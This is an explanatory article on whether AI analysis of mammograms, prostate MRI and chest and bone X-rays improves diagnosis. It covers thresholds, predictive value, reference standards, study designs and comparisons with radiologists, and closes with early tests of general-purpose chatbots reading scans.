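# Does AI medical image analysis improve diagnosis? Trials, errors, and cases where AI and physicians disagreed

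## What does AI do with a scan, and what would count as a better diagnosis?

AI medical image analysis software finds, outlines or measures signs of disease in X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. Hospitals use it mostly alongside radiologists, the physicians who specialise in reading scans. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The same article gives a human error rate of 3 to 5 percent in reading diagnostic images, or around 40 million errors a year worldwide.

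Most AI products for medical scans do one narrow job, such as looking for cancer on a mammogram or bleeding on a head scan, unlike chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions of any kind. Researchers have tested the specialised products most thoroughly in breast screening, where women without symptoms have a mammogram every two or three years.

### From image to flag

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe how a Google system that they ran at 12 London screening sites processed mammograms. A screening mammogram consists of four images, two of each breast. A hospital computer detected new names on the clinic list, fetched the images, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent the images to a server that ran the AI. The server returned a verdict on the whole examination and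 on each breast, with suspicious areas marked. The results typically came back 18 minutes after the scan, and the first human reader typically looked at the images after two days.

The AI assesses a scan with a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on labelled scans, such as mammograms marked by whether the woman turned out to have cancer. The training software compares the network's output with the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down a rule for what a tumour looks like, so a radiologist usually can't find out how the network reached its answer. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe two main designs. Convolutional networks pass small filters across the image to detect edges, shapes and textures, while vision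 transformers divide the image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another.

The AI gives each scan a score. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms, and its scores run from 0 to 100. A higher score means the software rates the scan as more suspicious, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of cancer. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and every scan at or above it is flagged.

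At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Blum and colleagues chose a threshold of 23, which gave the highest sum of the two. At that setting, the software flagged 18.6 percent of the women and caught 109 of 130 cancers, a sensitivity of 83.8 percent. The radiologists, working without AI, had called back only 3.1 percent of the women.

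Scores also depended on the X-ray machine. A threshold of 23 was too strict for images from a Philips machine, which tended to get low scores, and too lax for images from a Siemens one. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 caught four more cancers and added roughly 190 false alarms. Raising the Siemens threshold to 37 removed about 1,250 false alarms and missed two more cancers. Neither change altered the network. The people who run the screening programme must decide whether avoiding about 1,250 false alarms justifies missing two cancers, since more training data can't answer that question.

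A threshold that works well on one set of scans can also work poorly on later ones. Kelly and colleagues set their threshold using mammograms from around 2016. When they switched the system on in late 2023, it flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

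### Why most flags are false when the disease is rare

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them (0.6 percent) have breast cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar rate in Germany, 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, both respectable figures.

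| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 497 | 548 |
| Cleared | 9 | 9,443 | 9,452 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The test finds 51 of the 60 cancers. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,940 healthy women, and 5 percent of a very large group is a lot of people. The share of flagged people who really have the disease is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 51 ÷ (51 + 497) ≈ 9%

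So about ten out of eleven flags are wrong, even though the test is working as it should. In a group of 10,000 people of whom half have cancer, the same test produces 4,250 correct flags and 250 false ones, and the PPV rises to 94 percent. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) point out in *ESR Essentials* that the studies companies submit for regulatory approval commonly contain about 50 percent diseased cases. Companies do this because they would otherwise need enormous samples to study a rare disease, but a hospital that relies on the PPV from such a study will get a much lower one if few of its patients have the disease.

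Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, misleads in a different way. The test in the table is right 94.9 percent of the time. A program that labeled every woman cancer-free would be right 99.4 percent of the time but would find no cancers.

Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare systems without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning, because a system in clinical use operates at one threshold, while the AUC averages over all of them.

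All these numbers also depend on knowing who had the disease. A study's reference standard is the evidence used to determine this, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or the opinion of an expert panel. The choice of reference standard can matter more than the choice of software. Kelly and colleagues report that the Google system had a sensitivity of 91 percent when they counted only cancers that the screening programme found at the time. Sensitivity fell to 54 percent when they added all cancers found over the following 39 months. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 44 percent by this stricter standard.

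The looser standard favors the human readers. If only the cancers they found count, they have by definition missed none, and an AI system can at best match them. The longer follow-up is fairer to the software, but it may penalize both the software and the readers for missing cancers that were invisible or not yet present on the day of the scan. A sensitivity figure is close to useless for comparing studies without its reference standard.

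### Where AI fits into the reading of scans

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues explain that in Germany two radiologists read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case in a conference with a senior colleague. British programmes send disagreements to arbitration, where a further human review decides the result, and some centres arbitrate every case a reader flags. If the suspicion stands, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, about 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. An interval cancer is one found after a clear result and before the next scheduled screening. Some interval cancers grew quickly after the scan, while others were visible on it and the readers missed them.

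AI can enter this process at several points, and the same network can do quite different work depending on where it sits.

In triage, the AI's output decides which scans are read first, or how many people read each one. In the United States, software cleared only for triage may flag and prioritise patients but is not meant to detect or diagnose disease (RAPS, *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*). Screening researchers use "triage" more broadly. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes schemes in which no human reads the lowest-scoring mammograms, as well as the Swedish MASAI trial, in which one person read most mammograms and two people read the highest-risk ones.

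AI can assist radiologists as they read a scan by putting marks or scores on the screen. Older programs only marked a region, while newer ones also rate how suspicious it looks. The radiologist makes the decision in both cases.

When AI serves as a second reader, it replaces one of the two humans, and disagreements between it and the remaining human go to arbitration. This arrangement is tolerable largely because the arbitrator dismisses the AI's false alarms. A simpler version skips arbitration and recalls every woman flagged by either the AI or the human. Sossavi and colleagues list a German simulation of that rule in which recalls could have risen from 13 to 25 percent of women, in a group whose recall rate was already unusually high.

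A safety net shows an alert only after a radiologist has called a scan normal, and only if the software rates that scan as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again. The German study used this together with a second function that tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the worklist.

In report drafting, a newer use, the software writes a preliminary text, and the radiologist corrects and signs it. Hartsock and colleagues cite a study in which drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds without increasing clinically significant errors. In June 2026 the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its chest X-ray drafting tool a "breakthrough" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's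 review but does not clear the product for sale.

In its most autonomous use, the software reports the scan itself. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. It is the first certification of its kind, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the software right away.

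### How researchers test whether it helps

The cheapest way to test the software is to run it on stored scans from patients whose outcomes are already known. This can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, and most of the 13 screening studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled used this method. But it is poor at measuring whether AI finds cancers that radiologists miss, which is where AI might be most useful. If the software flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared years ago, there is often no way to tell whether she had cancer at the time, because nobody did further tests on her. Stored scans also can't show what a radiologist would have done with the flag.

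In a reader study, physicians read a fixed set of stored scans with or without AI, and researchers compare the results. The *ESR Essentials* recommendations on breast imaging describe one in which sensitivity rose from 83 to 86 percent and specificity from 77 to 79 percent with AI. But the physicians know that no patient depends on their answers, and the set usually contains far more disease than they would see in a normal working day. The same recommendations summarise a review in which AI on its own clearly beat radiologists in reader studies of digital mammograms (AUC 0.87 against 0.81), but did about as well as radiologists when compared with their original readings of consecutive screening patients. Part of the AI's lead in reader studies may therefore come from radiologists doing worse in the laboratory than at work.

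A before-and-after study compares real patients seen in the months before a clinic installs AI with those seen in the months after. Sossavi and colleagues include one from the United States in which detection rose from 5.9 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with larger numbers, the result could also reflect other changes at the clinic over the same period, such as a new scanner, new staff or older patients.

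Comparing patients side by side avoids the problem of time, but the groups can differ from the start. In the German study, radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan. They used it more often for mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, so 59.4 percent of the scans in the AI group had that tag, against 53.3 percent in the comparison group. This made the AI group look healthier at the outset. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks suggest that the correction worked, but this method can only account for differences that researchers have identified and measured.

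In a randomised trial, chance decides whose scan goes through the AI route, so any differences between the two groups at the start are accidental, including those nobody has thought of. Randomised trials therefore carry the most weight on whether AI changed an outcome, but they are slow and expensive, and each tests only one or two ways of using one product. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used a compromise design in Aberdeen. They ran one use of AI live and simulated others on the same women, for 17 variants in all. They concede that the simulations could not fully show how readers would change their behaviour.

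### From a better reading to a longer life

A study's design determines how far to trust its result, but the result applies only to what the study measured, so even a flawless trial of reading speed is evidence only about speed.

Radiologists have long had a six-level scale for this, which Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. The first level is technical quality, such as whether the software runs and gives the same answer twice. The second is the accuracy of the software alone, the third is its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, the fourth is its effect on treatment, the fifth is its effect on the patient's health or survival, and the sixth is its costs and benefits to society. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the published studies of 173 AI products on the European market by these levels. As of March 2023, a third of the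 products had no peer-reviewed study. Only about 24 percent of the newer papers reached the third level or higher, a share that had barely changed since 2020, and fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor.

The gap matters more because success at one step may not carry over to the next. A correct flag helps only if the people who see it believe it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) combined one human reader with AI on stored NHS mammograms. At least one of the two flagged 32 percent of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, but after human arbitration only 9 percent were still flagged.

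Faster results can also fail to help patients. The Google system in London had its results ready about two days before the first human reading, but no woman got her answer any sooner because the researchers kept the system's output from the readers during the test. In ordinary use, a quick alert shortens the wait only if somebody opens the scan earlier and a scanner, a bed or a surgeon is free. The benefit also depends on the disease, since minutes matter far more in a stroke than in a tumour that has been growing for years.

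Finding a disease earlier does not by itself prolong life. Suppose a woman's cancer would have caused symptoms in 2029 and killed her in 2035. If screening finds it in 2026 but treatment works no better, she still dies in 2035, yet her recorded survival after diagnosis rises from six years to nine. Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. This raises the number of detected cancers but brings the patient only treatment and worry. To avoid both problems, researchers have to compare deaths across whole groups, including people in whom no cancer was found, and in breast screening that takes many years. A quicker substitute is to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

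### What "AI overrode the doctor" can mean

Physicians have been overriding computers for decades. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that they dismiss about half of the automatic warnings in electronic records, such as those about drug interactions. Stories about AI in radiology often describe the reverse, a machine overruling a physician. That description covers at least four situations, and a different person makes the decision in each.

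An alert sometimes changes a physician's mind. In the German study, the safety net showed an alert on 2,233 of some 260,000 mammograms in the AI group, each time after a radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

An AI reading can also replace an earlier human decision when human reviewers agree with it. In Aberdeen, AI flagged 1,345 women whom the routine double reading had cleared. Human arbiters reviewed all of these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. They left the original decision in place for the other 1,290.

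Software makes the final decision only when its result takes effect without a human check, as when it files a mammogram as normal and nobody opens the images. Even then it does not overrule a radiologist, because no radiologist has read that scan. The people who approved the system and set its threshold are responsible for the result, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

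Lastly, a patient may show a scan or a report to a chatbot and trust its answer over the physician's. In that case the patient, not a hospital system, has chosen between the two opinions, and the chatbot may lack the medical history, earlier scans and examination findings behind the physician's view. Hartsock and colleagues cite this loss of context, along with the misreading of ambiguous findings, as reasons to keep a clinician involved when such tools explain results to patients.

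## How accurate are specialised AI systems compared with radiologists?

The best specialised AI systems now read screening mammograms and prostate MRI about as well as a practising radiologist, and in some comparisons better. Results are less consistent on chest and bone X-rays, where the software does roughly as well as emergency physicians and, more often than not, worse than an experienced radiologist.

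Nearly all of this evidence comes from stored scans. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that compared AI with human readers, or readers with and without AI. Eighteen used old scans, two followed new patients, and one was a randomised trial, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. None measured patients' health outcomes. The review may have missed relevant studies, because the team could not obtain 23 reports and a filter on one database may have excluded eligible ones. But the pattern matches a much larger review that it cites, in which 98 percent of 535 studies of AI in radiology were retrospective and only 31 percent tested the software on outside data.

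### Mammograms

In one of the largest recent comparisons, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five NHS screening services and compared its output with the NHS readers' original decisions. The readers could also look at any earlier mammograms, while the AI received only the four new images. Over 39 months, 2,001 of the women were found to have cancer. Of these cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 between screenings and 789 at the next round.

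Counting all of them, the AI was about ten percentage points more sensitive than the first human reader but slightly less specific (94.3 percent against 95.2 percent). In this group, the AI flagged about 210 more cancers and about 1,000 more healthy women than the first reader. Kelly and colleagues call the AI's specificity "noninferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance, in this case five percentage points. Among 114,000 healthy women, that margin would have allowed about 5,700 extra false alarms.

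The AI flagged 25 percent of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88 percent of those cases but the tumour itself in only 58 percent, so it correctly located roughly one interval cancer in seven. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the work, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the system could "detect" a quarter of the interval cancers that double reading had missed. "Flag" is the safer word, since these women had no further tests at the time.

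The AI also missed cancers that human readers had caught, including about 76 of the 876 found at the original screening. Kelly and colleagues then simulated a programme in which the AI replaced the second human reader. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had flagged. Most cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade (215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40).

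The software did best on women who had never been screened before. It flagged 7.1 percent of them, while the first reader flagged 11.8 percent. It also found slightly more cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. At repeat screenings it found the most cancers but also flagged the most women. Earlier mammograms probably explain the contrast, since they help human readers a great deal. They can show that a lump has looked the same for six years, which suggests it is harmless.

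Kelly and colleagues found no consistent gaps by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. They could not rule out that the AI was more than five percentage points less sensitive than the first reader for women from the most deprived areas and women of mixed ethnicity. But the mixed-ethnicity group contained only 21 cancers, so one or two cases could change the result. They estimate that a firm answer for any single group would require 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. They also excluded most women who never returned for another screening, who may be the women the health service reaches least well.

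When the team first switched on the AI in London, it flagged too many women, probably in part because of the X-ray machines. On the stored scans, it had flagged 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic model, against 6.3 percent on an older one. Its AUC in the live test was 0.98, the same as on the stored scans when the team counted cancers in a comparable way. The software still ranked cancerous breasts above healthy ones about as well as before, so the problem was the old threshold for flagging a scan. A good AUC at one hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that the same threshold will work at another.

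#### One reader or two?

Most of these figures compare the AI with a single reader, but British breast screening uses at least two readers for each woman. The table shows what the second reader and arbitration added in the NHS data.

| | Women recalled or flagged | Cancers among them, per 1,000 women screened |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 5.5% | 7.5 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 4.0% | 8.0 |
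| AI alone | 6.5% | 9.3 |

Double reading finds more cancers than the first reader alone and recalls fewer women. The AI alone found more cancers than double reading, but it would have recalled about 60 percent more women. An AI that outperforms the first reader has therefore matched only part of the existing system. In practice, human arbiters would also have to accept the cases it flags. In a companion study, arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, according to Xi and Golden.

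### Prostate MRI

Radiologists score suspicious areas on a prostate MRI from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy. They look for "clinically significant" cancer, which pathologists define by how abnormal the cells look under a microscope (Gleason grade group 2 or higher). Grade group 1 cancers are low-risk, and finding them is often overdiagnosis.

Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, trained an AI system on about 9,200 Dutch examinations and tested it on 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up showed which patients had significant cancer. On 400 of the test scans, they compared the AI with 62 radiologists from 20 countries, who had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. The AI's AUC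 was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86. At a threshold where the AI detected the same share of cancers as the radiologists (89.4 percent), it produced half as many false positives.

The researchers also compared the AI with the readings in the patients' own records, this time on all 1,000 scans. The radiologists who made those readings knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The AI no longer had a lead in this comparison. At a sensitivity of 96.1 percent, its specificity was 68.9 percent and the radiologists' was 69.0 percent. Saha and colleagues write that non-inferiority "was not confirmed", which is odd because the confidence interval they report stays inside their five-point margin.

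A larger follow-up, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. The same group trained a leaner version of the system on more than 18,000 scans and tested it on men from three trials elsewhere. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for 476 men with suspected cancer in the international PRIME trial, 0.89 for 1,108 men in a Stockholm screening trial, and 0.84 for 390 men in a British one.

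In the PRIME group, the AI's assessment matched the final diagnosis for 83 percent of the men, compared with 67.4 percent for radiologists. Much of this gap may come from the way the study made the comparison.

The radiologists' figure does not come from anyone who read these men's scans. In the study's protocol, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, explain that they estimated it from the 62 radiologists in the earlier study, who had read 400 other scans. Those radiologists agreed with the diagnosis for 89.5 percent of the men with significant cancer, but only 58.1 percent of the men without it. About 30 percent of the PRIME group had significant cancer, so the protocol's estimate was:

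0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% ≈ 67.5%

Radiologists do badly on healthy men because they count a PI-RADS score of 3 as positive. They set the bar this low deliberately, because they would rather order an unnecessary biopsy than miss a cancer. The AI's threshold was the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In a simulation included in the protocol, a hypothetical AI with an AUC of 0.85 agreed with the diagnosis 77.2 percent of the time at that kind of threshold, but only 67.0 percent of the time at the radiologists' specificity. Even a nearly perfect AI, with an AUC of 0.99, reached just 69.9 percent at that specificity. The choice of threshold could therefore account for around 10 points of the 15.6-point difference.

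The reference standard was also weaker than in the earlier study. Doctors rarely biopsy a man whose MRI looks clear, so a third of the PRIME group and about two-thirds of the Stockholm group had neither a biopsy nor follow-up results. For these men, the reference standard was agreement between at least two expert radiologists. If the AI flagged a real cancer that the experts had overlooked, the study would have counted it as a false alarm. For this reason, Saha and colleagues tested whether the AI was interchangeable with routine readings rather than whether it was better. Their conclusion that its performance was "comparable" is a fair reading of the data.

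The two screening groups also show that a threshold that works well in one population may not work as well in another. At a stricter setting, the AI found about 26 percent more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in the Stockholm men, but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the British men, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19 percent.

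Radiologists tended to do slightly better than AI in smaller studies. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared a commercial product with the original readings of 252 men's scans at six British sites, where a multidisciplinary team supported the radiologists. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 73 percent, against 95 and 67 percent for the AI. The researchers call this a match because they had decided to accept a difference of up to 10 percent. But they also assumed that men with a clear MRI and no biopsy were healthy, which makes the radiologists who called those scans clear look more accurate. Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, trained and tested a system on men from a Swedish screening trial. The system was less specific than the radiologists, according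 to Ward's *AI comes under scrutiny in Swedish prostate MRI study*.

### Chest and bone X-rays

A chest X-ray can show many conditions, including a collapsed lung, pneumonia, a tumour or a broken rib, and the same program may be excellent at detecting one and poor at detecting another. Silva-Afonso and colleagues found this in a study included in Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues' review, which tested two commercial programs on X-rays from a Spanish emergency department. Three radiologists agreed on the correct findings, using further imaging or clinical data when needed.

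The chest program caught 64.4 percent of abnormalities, compared with 49.2 percent for emergency physicians and 83.9 percent for an expert radiologist. It caught only 40.4 percent of cases of consolidation, the filled-in lung tissue typical of pneumonia. The bone program caught 87.5 percent of fractures, the same as the emergency physicians. The expert caught 77.1 percent, though with 48 fractures in the sample that difference could be chance. The bone program did much worse on dislocations (60 percent) and on fluid in the joints (25 percent).

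Pastor and colleagues, also in the review, used CT scans to establish which of 94 French patients had fractures, and their radiologist outperformed the software on every measure. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with two young radiologists, taking one senior radiologist's reading as correct. The AI system found far more abnormalities than they did but raised many more false alarms.

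| Study | Scans | Reference standard | AI sensitivity / specificity | Radiologist sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva-Afonso, chest | 346 X-rays | Three radiologists | 64% / 90% | 84% / 96% |
| Silva-Afonso, fractures | 261 X-rays | Three radiologists | 88% / 88% | 77% / 96% |
| Pastor, fractures | 94 patients | CT | 82% / 69% | 92% / 88% |
| Young radiologists, chest | 500 X-rays | One senior radiologist | 97% / 64% | 81–83% / 93–96% |

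The AI had the lower specificity in all four comparisons, partly because of its settings. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, one program flagged between 30 and 76 percent of about 15,800 chest X-rays, depending on which of three thresholds the researchers applied. Alerts on three-quarters of X-rays give a hospital very little information. Results also differ between products. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays and found that one was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other was more specific for the same findings.

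Accuracy also depends on the size of the abnormality, even for a single condition. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* tested a program on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, a position in which the air from a collapsed lung is hard to see, and checked its results against CT scans. The program detected 97.4 percent of the large collapses but only 44.9 percent of those measuring 35 millimetres or less. Its overall sensitivity was 61 percent, but a hospital can't tell from that figure how well the software will detect the cases that concern it most.

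### Why published accuracy tends to run high

A study can report high accuracy simply because almost everyone in it is ill. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* tested a licensed product on 959 men, of whom 86.5 percent had significant cancer. The AI was right 84 percent of the time, with a positive predictive value of 90.3 percent, and the radiologists had similar figures. But diagnosing significant cancer in every man, without an MRI, would have been right 86.5 percent of the time. Specificity, the share of men without significant cancer who were correctly identified, better reflects how hard the task was. It was 37.2 percent for the AI and 20.9 percent for the radiologists. Four of the 21 studies in the review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues used enriched or highly selected samples, including one of mammograms in which exactly half the women had cancer.

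AI also does better against radiologists who lack what they normally rely on. The PI-CAI study measured something close to this. Its AI outperformed radiologists who read scans for an experiment, but only matched those who had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. Some of that difference may come from the scans, because the experiment used only 400 of the 1,000. Besides the scans, the AI received each man's age, prostate size and level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer.

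*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* points out that many evaluations of chest X-ray software take a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray as the truth. An abnormality that no one can see on the X-ray then never counts as a miss. In the comparison of two commercial tools mentioned above, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans taken within two weeks of the X-rays, but could see only 55.4 percent of them on the X-rays themselves. The researchers calculated sensitivity from the visible ones alone. This is fair to the software, which can't find what the image doesn't contain, but a patient who hears that a tool has 90 percent sensitivity will probably assume that the figure also covers disease that isn't visible on the X-ray.

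Labels taken from old written reports have the same weakness and also include any mistakes in those reports. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues judged one chest X-ray study to be at high risk of bias because it relied on a public dataset's labels, and another because its reference standard came from the same radiologists it was testing.

#### Shortcuts and unfamiliar scans

A neural network learns whatever separates the diseased images from the healthy ones in its training set. When that is something other than the disease, researchers call it shortcut learning. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that stamps a small marker on the image. A network could score well by learning to spot the marker. It would look accurate on new scans from that hospital but fail at a hospital with different equipment.

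One way to look for this is to check whether the AI marks the tumour. At two of the five NHS services, where staff had outlined the cancers on the images, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 61 percent of the women with cancer and correctly marked 55 percent of the tumours. This suggests that it was mostly responding to the cancers themselves. The evidence is weaker for cancers that the screening programme found only at the next round, where the AI marked the right spot in just 53 percent of the cases it flagged. The rest may be false alarms in women who happened to get cancer later, or the AI may be detecting some broader sign of risk in the breast, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

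Accuracy can also drop without any shortcut when new patients or scanners differ from those in the training data, a problem called dataset shift. In the review of 535 studies, performance fell by an average of 6 percent on outside data, but results ranged from a 4 percent improvement to a 44 percent decline. A hospital therefore can't rely on the average unless it knows its own results would be typical.

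The accuracy of AI on prostate MRI varies with the scans and patients it is tested on. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports an AUC of 0.93 on pooled outside tests and 0.83 on a separate public dataset. In *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) used scans of the same men from outside hospitals and from their own, so differences between patients could not explain differences in accuracy. Their AI performed only modestly on the outside scans, and it found more lesions when one of the key image types was of better quality. Accuracy can also depend on the reason for the scan. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, describes a product with an AUC of 0.81 across 600 men that did significantly worse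 in men under active surveillance, whose doctors were monitoring a known cancer instead of treating it.

Many developers never test their software on external scans. In *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm*, Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 30 studies of prostate MRI software published since a well-known 2010s competition and found none that used scans they consider truly external.

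### How the errors differ

Many cases that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. In a study covered by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues compared an AI system with at least 73 radiologists on 540 Australian mammograms. They ranked the cases by difficulty for the radiologists and for the AI, and the two rankings agreed closely. The AI did better on the harder cancers, detecting 81.1 percent against the radiologists' 67.6 percent, but this was another enriched set, in which a third of the mammograms showed cancer.

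Radiologists and AI systems often miss different abnormalities, and this is clearest in CT scans of the lungs. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two radiologists with two commercial programs on scans from 102 patients, in which experts had identified 353 nodules and masses. The radiologists found 90 to 94 percent of them and the programs 80 to 89 percent. Radiologists tended to miss nodules that were faint and hazy. The programs had trouble when a patient had many nodules, when a nodule was near the centre of the chest, and when the abnormality was a large mass, which is often the easiest thing on a scan for a human to see. The programs also produced five to eight false alarms per scan, compared with two to four for the radiologists.

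Poor image quality may reduce AI's accuracy more than radiologists', though the evidence conflicts. On 573 British prostate MRIs, Pooch and colleagues found that a model's AUC was 0.71 on better images and 0.63 on worse ones, while the radiologists' performance stayed about the same. But AuntMinnie reported in August 2026 on a study of nearly 12,500 examinations at one medical centre in which both the radiologists and the AI did better with good images. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 77 to 85 percent and the AI's AUC from 0.92 to 0.99.

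If a radiologist and a program miss different things, using both should catch more than using either alone. Crombé and colleagues tested this on 969 patients with injured limbs, in one of the two studies in the 2026 review that followed new patients. Radiologists working with AI were right 97.6 percent of the time, against about 92 to 93 percent for two programs on their own and 93 percent for emergency physicians working without AI. Because the comparison included no radiologists working without AI, it doesn't show how much the software added to what they would have seen on their own.

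## Can general-purpose chatbots read X-rays and MRI scans?

General-purpose chatbots can correctly read some difficult X-rays and MRI scans, and the best one gets nearly as many hard cases right as radiologists do. But a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In July 2026, a research group at Ashoka University in India published a test of 16 models on 200 hard cases, with points deducted for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758.

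### How a chatbot differs from a specialised detector

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on multimodal language models, which take in text and images and produce text. The model converts the image and the question into numbers, then writes its answer a fragment at a time, calculating at each step which fragment is likely to come next. This lets it respond to questions about any kind of scan, but the answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the image.

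Unlike a mammography detector, a chatbot has no threshold set for a clinical task, so a hospital can't adjust it to miss fewer cancers or raise fewer false alarms. It just writes a diagnosis, such as "pulmonary tuberculosis". A user can ask how sure it is, but the reply is only more generated text. Microsoft's *Introducing CARE-X* lists the lack of calibrated confidence among the gaps in current radiology models of this kind. If a model's confidence were calibrated, the answers it gave with 80 percent confidence would be right 80 percent of the time.

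Chatbots also usually receive less of the scan than radiologists do. An MRI examination can contain hundreds of images, but people typically upload only a few to a chatbot. Whoever picked those images has already done part of the radiologist's job by finding the abnormal area.

Researchers have begun to test general-purpose models on whole scans. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 every slice of each brain scan in order. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), models work as agents that open the scan files themselves. On one set of three knee MRIs, Claude Opus 5.5 displayed each knee in three planes, ran extra readings to settle doubtful findings, and answered all six questions about ligaments and cartilage correctly. It failed on another set. On a chest CT, it got five of six findings right but missed a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach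 pushes up into the chest. It had displayed the scan properly, so it probably failed to recognize the hernia, although the label came from a written report that may have been wrong. Single runs like these, or an anecdote about Claude reading a shoulder MRI, can't show how often a model succeeds.

### Radiology's Last Exam, version 1

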